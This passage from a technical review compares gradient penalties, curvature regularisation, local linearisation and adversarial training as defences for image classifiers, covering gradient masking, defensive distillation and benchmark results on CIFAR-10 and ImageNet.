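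### How curvature cancels a small gradient

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, give a formula for the effect of curvature when the loss is quadratic around the image. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the prediction, g the gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H, the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The smallest successful perturbation then has a Euclidean length of at least

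(‖g‖₂/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

and exactly this length if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The table gives the value for c = 1.

| Gradient length | No curvature | ν = 10 | ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Without curvature, cutting the gradient tenfold makes the image ten times as hard to attack. With a curvature of ν = 100, the same cut makes it only about 7% harder. Even a gradient of zero would leave an adversarial example at a distance of √(2c/ν), or 0.14. Real gradients point roughly in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.43 between the two, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

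### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

A defence causes gradient masking if it leaves attackers without useful gradients while adversarial examples remain. The best-known case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It is not a gradient penalty, but its purpose was the same, to make a network less sensitive to its input. It works in four steps:

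1. Train a network whose scores are divided by a temperature T, such as 100, before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for the training images.
3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities, again with temperature T.
4. Use the second network with T = 1.

On MNIST, a temperature of 100 cut the success rate of the pixel-by-pixel JSMA attack from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%, and gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰. Papernot and colleagues took the small gradients as evidence of a smoother network and thought it unclear how an attacker could adapt.

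The explanation turned out to be the scale of the scores. Training divides the scores by T, so the second network learns scores about T times as large, and they stay that large when the division stops. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and to 482 in a distilled one. This is the same effect as in the last row of the rescaling table, but large enough that most gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. When they divided the scores by T again before computing gradients and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels, the attack turned 96.4% of the digits into a wrong class chosen in advance, compared with 86% for an ordinary network.

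The attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* avoid the problem by using differences between scores, and they succeeded on every distilled network and image tested. On MNIST, the distillation temperature had no effect on how far the attacks had to change an image. But on CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance was 0.60 with distillation and 0.33 without. The paper's conclusion that distillation added almost no value may therefore be slightly too harsh.

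Other defences shared distillation's weakness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Some contained steps with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that gradients vanished or exploded. The attacks replaced the steps that lacked useful derivatives with smooth approximations in the backward pass, averaged gradients over the randomness, or searched over different variables. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences without this weakness.

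Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

| Warning sign | Why it suggests masking |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it |
| An attack without access to the network's weights beats one with access | Access can only help an attacker |
| An attack with no limit on its budget fails on some images | It could replace the image with one from another class |
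| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | A useful gradient should guide the search better than chance |
| A much larger budget does not raise the success rate | It allows every smaller perturbation and many more |

A defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients, especially if it injects random noise. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had come to treat the list as a sufficient test. Other useful checks are to give the attack more steps and new starting points, replace cross-entropy with a difference between scores, and try adversarial examples made on an undefended network.

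Finlay and Oberman tested their penalised networks with PGD and three other attacks, including one that uses no gradients. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, which is evidence against severe gradient masking. But another attack found a closer one for a significant share of images, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated the networks' robustness.

### Penalising the change in the gradient

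Curvature regularisation grew out of an observation about adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples sharply reduced the curvature of its loss. With a budget of 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, it had 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so the extra steps helped the attacker little, as one would expect when the loss is nearly linear.

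To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they penalised curvature directly:

λ ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖₂², where z = sign(∇ₓL) / ‖sign(∇ₓL)‖₂

For small h, the difference between the two gradients is close to hHz, so the penalty measures curvature along z. Measuring curvature in every direction would take many backward passes, and z is a good choice because the gradient tends to point in directions of high curvature. A larger h also makes the penalty sensitive to changes in the gradient over the distances an attack covers.

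Twenty epochs of fine-tuning to reduce curvature raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. A wider network reached 41.4% under attack. Its accuracy was still 41.1% with more PGD steps and 44.5% under a gradient-free attack, so there was little sign of gradient masking. Low curvature therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the robustness that adversarial training achieves.

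### Local linearisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, search for the place where the linear approximation is worst. For each image they define

γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇ₓL(x)| over all δ within the budget

which resembles ω(ε) but applies to a single image and counts errors in both directions. A few steps of PGD find the perturbation δ with the largest error. Training then minimises

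L(x) + λ γ(ε, x) + μ |δᵀ∇ₓL(x)|

The second term keeps the loss nearly linear, and the third limits its slope along δ. The loss can change by at most γ plus the absolute first-order change, so the method acts on two of the conditions above.

Training with only two attack steps gives the clearest evidence that linearity prevents masking. On CIFAR-10, two-step adversarial training ended with 0% accuracy under an attack that tries every wrong class in turn, while a network trained with two steps on the linearity term alone kept 44.5%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, two-step linearisation took 7 hours and 30-step adversarial training took 36. The linearised network was also more accurate, both under attack (47.0% versus 39.7%) and on clean images (72.7% versus 69.2%).

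The advantage did not extend to large perturbations. At 16/255, both methods had only about 6% accuracy under attack, and linearisation had much lower clean accuracy (51.2% against 64.1%).

Qin and colleagues also retested curvature regularisation. Its published CIFAR-10 network was 37.6% accurate under their strongest attack. A version they trained themselves reached 45.4%, compared with 51.1% for linearisation on the same architecture.

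### Low-curvature networks

Both of these curvature measures depend on the scale of the scores, since dividing all scores by ten also divides their second derivatives by ten. Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the spectral norm of H by the length of the gradient. They prove that the curvatures and slopes of the layers limit the whole network's normalised curvature, and they build the network so that training can control these curvatures and slopes.

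Its activation function is a centred softplus,

(1/β) log((1 + e^(βx))/2)

which approaches the straight line x/2 as β goes to zero and approaches ReLU as β grows. Each layer learns its own β, and a penalty keeps it small. The linear layers have a spectral norm of 1, and a further penalty limits how strongly the normalisation layers can amplify their inputs. None of this requires computing second derivatives.

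The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Loss gradient | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 19.7 | 271 | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature | 77.3% | 22.0 | 70 | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.2% | 8.9 | 89 | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 9.9 | 25 | 42.7% |
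| Curvature regularisation | 76.5% | 8.9 | 116 | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 8.0 | 64 | 45.0% |

Low curvature alone hardly helps, because the slope is still steep. The gradient penalty provides most of the robustness, and also reducing the curvature adds another 4.6 points. Curvature regularisation gives almost the same gradient, curvature and robustness as the gradient penalty, so in this experiment it may have worked mainly by making gradients smaller. However, the attack budget is small. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can move an image of this size more than eight times as far, and curvature matters more over longer distances.

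The gradient penalty also cut normalised curvature by two thirds, although it contains no second derivative with respect to the input. Part of the loss's curvature comes from the softmax and grows with the square of the scores' Jacobian, so a smaller Jacobian reduces that part of the curvature.

Small gradients at training images may also not carry over to test images. Srinivas and colleagues found that loss gradients were more than ten times as large at test images as at training images, with or without the gradient penalty. Much of this difference is probably one of scale, because a network is most confident on images it has fitted, and confidence shrinks the loss gradient. Normalised curvature was nearly the same on both sets.

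### Why ReLU makes the penalty hard to optimise

To train a gradient penalty down, double backpropagation needs to know how the slope changes with the weights. In a network with one hidden layer of activations σ, the output is Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ) and its gradient is

Σᵢ aᵢ σ′(wᵢᵀx + bᵢ) wᵢ

Training can reduce the gradient norm by changing aᵢ and wᵢ directly, or by moving a unit to a flatter part of its activation function. The second route depends on σ″, the activation's second derivative. For ReLU, σ′ is 0 or 1 and σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, so this part of the training signal disappears. A penalty on the gradient of the scores then provides no training signal for the biases bᵢ, even though changing a bias could switch off a steep unit.

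A function can have zero slope at an input and still rise steeply nearby. For example, 100 · ReLU(x − 0.01) has zero slope at x = 0, so the penalty and its derivatives are zero there. But moving x to 0.03 raises the output from 0 to 2. Replacing the ReLU with a softplus (β = 100) makes the slope at x = 0 about 27, so the penalty can act there, before x reaches the steep part.

Finite differences reduce the problem, because a step of finite length can cross a kink. Qin and colleagues used softplus throughout, since their method assumes a smooth loss. In their tests of other defences, switching to softplus raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 46.9% to 49.8%, but left that of TRADES, a related method, almost unchanged at 50.8% and 50.5%. The most direct evidence on gradient penalties comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, which compares ReLU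 with GELU, a smooth alternative.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that smoother activations do not always make a network more robust. Yu, Su and Zhu tested three families of smooth activations, including softplus, in which one parameter sets the largest value of the second derivative, σ″. They varied the activations from nearly linear to sharply bent and trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three kinds of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was consistently highest when the largest σ″ was between 4 and 10. With a value of 7, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached up to 54.8%, compared with 51.4% for ReLU (largest σ″ infinite), 51.7% for GELU (0.8) and 48.1% for Swish (0.5).

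Yu and colleagues attribute the lower limit to limited capacity, since a network of almost linear units can fit fewer functions. The network's clean accuracy also fell. They attribute the upper limit to sharper curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, whereas an attacker exploits curvature with respect to the input. They ran each setting once and did not test gradient penalties.

The range from 4 to 10 also depends on scale. A network using softplus with parameter 1 can reproduce softplus with parameter β by multiplying the input by β and dividing the output by β, so both versions can represent the same functions. The best range therefore probably reflects initialisation and training, and it may shift with a different initialisation or weight decay.

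## How much robustness have the penalties bought in tests?

In the strongest test so far, an ImageNet classifier trained with a penalty on the loss gradient reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. Results from earlier tests varied widely. One study concluded that the penalty was at least as good as adversarial training, while in another, a penalised ImageNet network failed on almost every image at a larger attack budget.

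### Attacks made for other networks

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation on three sets of small greyscale images: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). Their network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. They compared the penalty with ordinary training, defensive distillation, and adversarial training on equal shares of clean images and FGSM images with a budget of 0.3.

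Each network was tested on FGSM images made to fool it (direct attacks) and on images made to fool the other networks (transferred attacks). Against transferred attacks, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better than the penalty at perturbation budgets up to 0.3, and the penalty was generally better at larger ones. But images made to fool the penalised network did fool it, and they fooled all the other networks equally well. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against direct attacks.

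Ross and Doshi-Velez's tests are too weak to support their conclusion that the penalty increases robustness as much as adversarial training or more. The accuracy comparisons relied on one-step attacks, and the adversarial baseline was trained with FGSM, which can leave a network defenceless against PGD. The penalty's advantage also appeared mainly at budgets larger than the one used in adversarial training. They chose the λ that gave the best accuracy on transferred FGSM images while keeping clean accuracy above 97% of its normal level, so they tuned the penalty for the kind of attack on which it later did well.

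They didn't report accuracy for JSMA or for an iterated attack that pushes an image towards a chosen wrong class, because many of the attacked images resembled that class. If an attack turns a 3 into something people read as an 8, the network is hardly wrong to label it an 8. To check the resemblance, they showed 30 attacked images to each of 11 people and asked for the two most plausible labels. The table gives the share of images for which people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label, and the share for which they found the network's mistake reasonable.

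| Judgement | Ordinary | Distilled | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target most plausible, MNIST | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Target most plausible, SVHN | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| Mistake reasonable, MNIST | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| Mistake reasonable, SVHN | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

On both datasets, people judged a larger share of the penalised network's mistakes reasonable than of the ordinarily trained network's, but the evidence is thin. The study collected only about 110 judgements per network, and the differences had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. A mistake also counted as reasonable if the person couldn't recognise any digit, so attacks that simply ruined the image raised the share. The study did not include an adversarially trained network, so it can't show whether the effect is specific to gradient penalties.

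*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that robust networks do not necessarily categorize images as humans do. It tested ImageNet networks trained adversarially with a budget of 4/255, but did not test gradient penalties.

### Stronger attacks on CIFAR-10

Finlay and Oberman used a harder test. They attacked 1,000 random images with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and two attacks that can work when gradients are uninformative, and recorded the closest adversarial example that any of the four found for each image. The networks were ResNeXt-34s with ReLU activations. To defend against ℓ∞ attacks, they penalised the squared ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, estimated with a finite difference.

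The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10. "Free" adversarial training is a faster variant that uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the attack.

| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.2 |
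| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.1 |
| Free adversarial, 2 repeats | 6.82% | 22.61% | 63.95% | 1.9 |
| Free adversarial, 8 repeats | 19.94% | 34.09% | 61.48% | 2.0 |

Finlay and Oberman write that adversarial training was better by about 5% at both attack budgets, but this doesn't match the table. At 8/255, adversarial training with the same budget leads the penalty by 12.67 points. The lead is close to 5 points only for the network trained at 2/255, at 4.79 points. At 2/255, the best adversarially trained network leads by 1.67 points, which is within the uncertainty of a test on 1,000 images.

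The network adversarially trained at 2/255 has a lower error than the strongly penalised network on clean images and at both attack budgets, so the penalty's only advantage over it is that training takes half the time. Compared with the network adversarially trained at 8/255, the penalised network makes far fewer mistakes on clean images and somewhat fewer under the small attack, but many more under the large one.

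Free adversarial training weakens the argument for the penalty based on speed. With two repeats, it took less than half as long as the penalty and had a lower clean error, but its error under attack was four to five points higher. With eight repeats, it was worse than the penalty on every measure except training time.

### The finite difference did most of the work

The published 2021 version of the study adds a comparison between the finite difference and exact double backpropagation. All the penalised networks in the next table have λ = 1 and differ only in how training computes the penalty. The step h is how far the finite difference moves the image.

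| Method | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | 12.62% | 33.95% | 80.37% |
| h = 0.0001 | 39.68% | 50.95% | 84.20% |
| h = 0.001 | 25.84% | 38.81% | 78.65% |
| h = 0.01 | 14.47% | 26.54% | 69.91% |
| h = 0.1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% |
| h = 1 | 5.51% | 45.93% | 83.86% |

The exact penalty, computed by double backpropagation, did much worse than the finite difference with h = 0.1, both on clean images and under attack. A larger step makes the penalty sensitive to changes in the slope around the image, as Finlay and Oberman intended. That can't fully explain the gap, because a very small step should behave almost like the exact penalty, yet it had three times the clean error.

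ReLU may explain this. When the image moves a short distance, few units switch on or off, but each switch changes the weight gradient abruptly, and the method divides that change by h. A smaller step makes these jumps rarer but larger, so training gets noisier. Double backpropagation ignores the switches, which avoids the noise but also misses part of the signal.

The best step, h = 0.1, is still small compared with the attack. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it moves each value by about 0.5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With h = 1, each value moves by about 4.6/255, and most of the robustness disappears. DataGrad, by contrast, got its best results on MNIST with a step as large as the attack.

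The penalised networks look better when the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. With λ = 1, the ℓ2 version of the penalty raised the average distance to an adversarial example from 0.12 to 0.81, compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255. But the adversarially trained network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the penalised network had a clean error of 20.31%. A weaker penalty reached a distance of 0.63 with a clean error of 8.03%, while adversarial training at 2/255 reached 0.66 with a clean error of 6.17%.

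Exact double backpropagation raised the ℓ2 distance to only 0.15, and it barely reduced the slope that an attacker exploits. The mean gradient of the difference between the best wrong output and the correct one was 2.75, compared with 3.05 after ordinary training and 0.35 with the finite difference.

Finlay and Oberman also used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The size of the majority gives a distance within which no ℓ2 attack can change the vote, except with a small probability of statistical error. At a distance of 0.25, this method could not rule out errors on 47% of images for the penalised network, compared with 90% for the ordinary one. In earlier work, the figures were 40% for networks trained with Gaussian noise and 26% for networks that combined noise with adversarial training. The penalty therefore gives some robustness that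 doesn't depend on the choice of attack, but less than methods designed for smoothing.

### A first attempt at ImageNet

The finite difference made penalised training on ImageNet practical. Training a ResNet-50 on four graphics cards took about 34 hours with the penalty and 20 hours without it. The table gives top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

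| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.94% | 90.21% | 98.94% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 7.66% | 70.56% | 97.53% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 10.26% | 52.79% | 95.93% |

The penalty helped considerably against attacks of size 2/255 but hardly at all at 8/255. However, Finlay and Oberman penalised the ℓ2 norm, which is not the dual norm for these attacks. They showed that the penalty could run on a large dataset, but did not have the computing time to train a baseline with adversarial training, the main alternative, for comparison.

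### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) made that comparison in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They used a base-size Swin transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates the patches to one another within small windows. Swin transformers use GELU, a smooth activation function. Training started from a network that had already learned ImageNet in the ordinary way and continued for 100 epochs on the objective

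0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The factor σ = 0.225 is there because the network receives pixel values divided by their standard deviation. Relative to the ordinary loss, the penalty has 1.5 times the weight that the first-order argument recommends for this budget. Training computed it exactly, by double backpropagation, and used only clean images.

The adversarial baseline also started from a pretrained network and used three-step PGD with the best recipe then available. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

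| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At the standard budget of 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and had slightly better clean accuracy. The two networks performed almost equally at smaller budgets, though an adversarial baseline trained for those budgets might have done better. A training step took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 seconds with adversarial training, and 0.75 seconds with ordinary training.

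Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested whether the robustness was only apparent. Doubling the number of iterations for most of AutoAttack's components raised its success rate by only 0.02%, and adding further attacks raised it by 0.08%. An attack transferred from the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, while a direct attack with 100-step PGD reduced it to 54%. Access to the network therefore helped the attacker, as expected if the robustness is real. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew.

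The penalty avoided the collapse that affects one-step adversarial training. A Swin transformer trained on FGSM images from random starting points became robust to FGSM but not to stronger attacks. At epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Even just before the collapse, this network was slightly less robust than the penalised one.

The result also held on a smaller scale. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 variant and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the penalised network had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and the adversarially trained one had 42.05%. Clean accuracy was 77.74% with the penalty and 69.81% with adversarial training.

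That adversarial baseline was weak, however. An archived leaderboard from about the end of 2020, on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists a ResNet-18 trained with fast one-step adversarial training. It reached 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% under AutoAttack, both higher than the penalised network's scores. The small-scale experiment therefore supports the claim that the penalty gives real robustness, but not the claim that it preserves clean accuracy better than adversarial training.

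### The activation function and the optimiser

To find out why the penalty worked so much better than in earlier studies, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with a smooth activation, either GELU or SiLU. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained each network for three epochs, including the one that kept its ReLUs. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either the penalty or adversarial training. They used the same recipe throughout and the same penalty weight for every network trained with the penalty.

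| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by one point with adversarial training. With a smooth activation, the penalty came within three points of adversarial training and had slightly higher clean accuracy.

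A clean accuracy of 16.94% means that training had failed, and a smaller penalty weight would have done less damage, so 6.82% shouldn't be taken as the upper limit for penalised ReLU networks. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks worked tolerably well with a finite difference, which can detect some of the kinks that double backpropagation ignores. The two studies agree that exact double backpropagation works badly in ReLU networks when the penalty is strong.

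The optimiser also mattered. The gradient norm changes drastically early in training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that accuracy could crash even in smooth networks if the learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt the step size for each weight. They used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, with half the learning rate of the adversarial recipe for the Swin transformer, and raised the penalty gradually to its full weight over the first five epochs. They suggest that unsuitable optimisers may have contributed to the disappointing results of earlier work, but did not rerun those experiments to check.

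### Where the remaining gap comes from

A stronger penalty closes only part of the gap with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues retrained the original penalised Swin transformer for another 30 epochs at different values of λ, with a weight of 2 − λ on the ordinary loss and λ on the penalty. Raising λ from 1.2 to 1.4 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.58% to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. This was the highest robust accuracy in the sweep, 3.64 points below that of adversarial training.

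Under 100-step PGD, the gap also widened as the attack budget increased, although it stayed below 10 points up to 32/255. One would expect this if the penalty controls the slope at the image but not farther away, and measurements on validation images support that explanation.

| Measurement | Gradient penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length (ℓ2) at the image | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Largest second derivative at the image | 0.79 | 0.75 |
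| Normalised curvature at the image | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Linearity error within 4/255 | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.82 × 10⁻⁵ |

The loss surfaces of the penalised and adversarially trained networks are almost indistinguishable at the images themselves. The ordinary network, by comparison, had a gradient length of 28.7 and a normalised curvature of about 10,000. The two differ more away from the images. The linearity error measures how far the loss at points between two random perturbations departs from a straight line, and it is more than twice as large in the penalised network. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images step by step in the direction of a PGD attack, the gradient and the curvature also rose faster in that network. A penalty on clean images therefore reproduces most of what adversarial training does to the loss surface, but misses some of its effect a short distance from those images.

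The networks also differed on the images that each misclassified without an attack. The adversarially trained network had large gradients on nearly all of these, while the penalised network had small gradients on many. Flattening the loss around these images cannot raise robust accuracy, because they already count as mistakes. A loss-gradient penalty acts most strongly on such images, so part of its effect is probably wasted.

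Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also noticed that adversarial training produces unusually small gradients in the green colour channel. But doubling the penalty on green reduced robust accuracy from 51.66% to 51.38%.

Applying the penalty at points other than the clean images helped slightly. Adding Gaussian noise to the images first raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Penalising the adversarially trained network's gradients at attacked images for one epoch raised its robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49%, but this requires an attack during training and so loses the penalty's speed advantage.

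### Robustness from gradients that follow edges

The gradients of robust networks tend to look like the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this by comparing the size of the correct class's gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edges there. The average correlation, on logarithmic scales, was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin transformer and +0.56 for both robust ones. The ordinary network was most sensitive to changes in flat regions such as sky, and the robust networks to changes along outlines.

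Alignment between a network's gradients and the edges in an image might be only a by-product of robustness, so researchers trained a network for it directly. They replaced the gradient penalty with a term that rewards similarity in direction between the gradient of a class score and a map of the image's edges, regardless of the gradient's length. They picked the class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigned higher probability. The resulting network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the latter being 62% of what adversarial training achieved.

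Two other versions failed. Training made no progress when they tried to align the gradient of the loss with the edges. When they aligned the absolute values of the class gradient, training succeeded but the network was not robust, because the gradient could match the edges while its sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel.

The successful version is good evidence that the pattern of a gradient matters, not only its average size. It is weaker evidence that the pattern causes robustness independently of size, because a term that makes gradients smooth and concentrated may also make them smaller. Image-like gradients are not enough by themselves. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks also learn to produce them, but RobustBench's archived leaderboard lists their accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 as 0.26%.

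### Total variation and adversarial training

In October 2026, a theoretical study brought gradient penalties and adversarial training closer together. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, considered classifiers with two classes and a single output f, where a higher output favours class 1. Their total-variation term measures how far an attacker can push the output in the wrong direction:

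- for an image of class 0, the largest value of f within the budget minus f(x), divided by ε
- for an image of class 1, f(x) minus the smallest value of f within the budget, divided by ε

Training adds ε times the average of these values to the ordinary loss, along with weight decay. Finlay and colleagues had used the same name for the average gradient norm, and by the dual-norm rule the two quantities converge as the budget shrinks. But at any realistic budget, computing the new term requires searching the neighbourhood of each image, so it doesn't save computation the way a penalty on clean images does.

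Lunk and colleagues prove a limit theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the training set and the network grow, and the attack budget and weight decay shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, the limit minimises the average dual norm of the gradient (a total-variation term) plus a measure of complexity. With some loss functions, training with the total-variation term is exactly equivalent to adversarial training. For ℓ∞ attacks the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, which favours gradients with many entries near zero. This would explain why adversarially trained networks have sparse gradients.

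The tests used cross-entropy, for which the equivalence isn't exact. In one, a network with 4,096 hidden units learned to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, with a training budget of about 15/255. Total variation gave slightly higher accuracy under PGD than adversarial training did. On artificial two-dimensional data, total variation was better on clean points and under small ℓ∞ attacks, while adversarial training was slightly better under large ones.

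This agrees with the earlier finding that the two approaches behave alike at small budgets, but it is limited evidence about practical defences. The networks had one hidden layer, the attacks were all PGD, and the theorem covers the limit as the budget goes to zero.

### Current standings

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the results of 186 robust networks from RobustBench. The most robust network on CIFAR-10 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet, the most robust is a large Swin transformer with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% at 4/255. Both use MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network.

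The next table compares the CIFAR-10 leader with the penalty and some older methods. The older methods' results come from the archived leaderboard. All accuracies are percentages, and the attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature regularisation | ResNet-18 | 83.11 | 38.50 |
| Gradient penalty | PreActResNet-18 | 77.74 | 39.60 |
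| One-step adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 83.34 | 43.21 |
| PGD adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Local linearisation | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28 | 52.81 |
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6 | 75.28 |

The leading network is far larger than the one trained with the penalty, so the gap between them may partly reflect size rather than training method. On the same architecture, the penalty is a few points behind adversarial training. Still, of the methods in the table that constrain the loss surface, only local linearisation does better than standard PGD training, and it searches for the worst perturbation at every step.

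Bunzel also compared each robust ImageNet network with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture and found that clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average in the robust networks. In the Swin transformer experiment, the gradient penalty reduced clean accuracy by 6.4 points and adversarial training reduced it by 7.0. The penalty is therefore not unusually harmful to clean accuracy, at least when the network has a smooth activation and a good training recipe.

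The penalty's speed is a less distinctive advantage than it was in 2019. Mehouachi and Jabari used one-step adversarial training with a norm chosen to avoid the collapse, and reached 42.43% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 79.81% clean accuracy. Their network was a WideResNet-28-10, much larger than the penalised one in the table. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per training step with the penalty. By the same count, one-step adversarial training needs about four, so it takes less computation where it remains stable.

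### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacks used. The same penalised Swin transformer has 63.59% accuracy under a transferred attack, 54% under 100-step PGD and 51.58% under AutoAttack. Mehouachi and Jabari's network had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD, almost nine points more than under AutoAttack. Ross and Doshi-Velez's favourable results come from transferred one-step attacks, which are weaker than any of these direct attacks. Finlay and Oberman's four attacks were a much better test, but AutoAttack might still have lowered their CIFAR-10 figures by several points.

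Differences in attack budget explain much of the contrast on ImageNet, but not all of it. Finlay and Oberman's worst result is for a budget of 8/255, twice the one that later became standard. At 2/255, which both studies tested, their best network had the correct class among its top five guesses for 47% of attacked images. The Swin transformer's top guess was correct for 66%, even though this is a stricter measure and the attacks were stronger.

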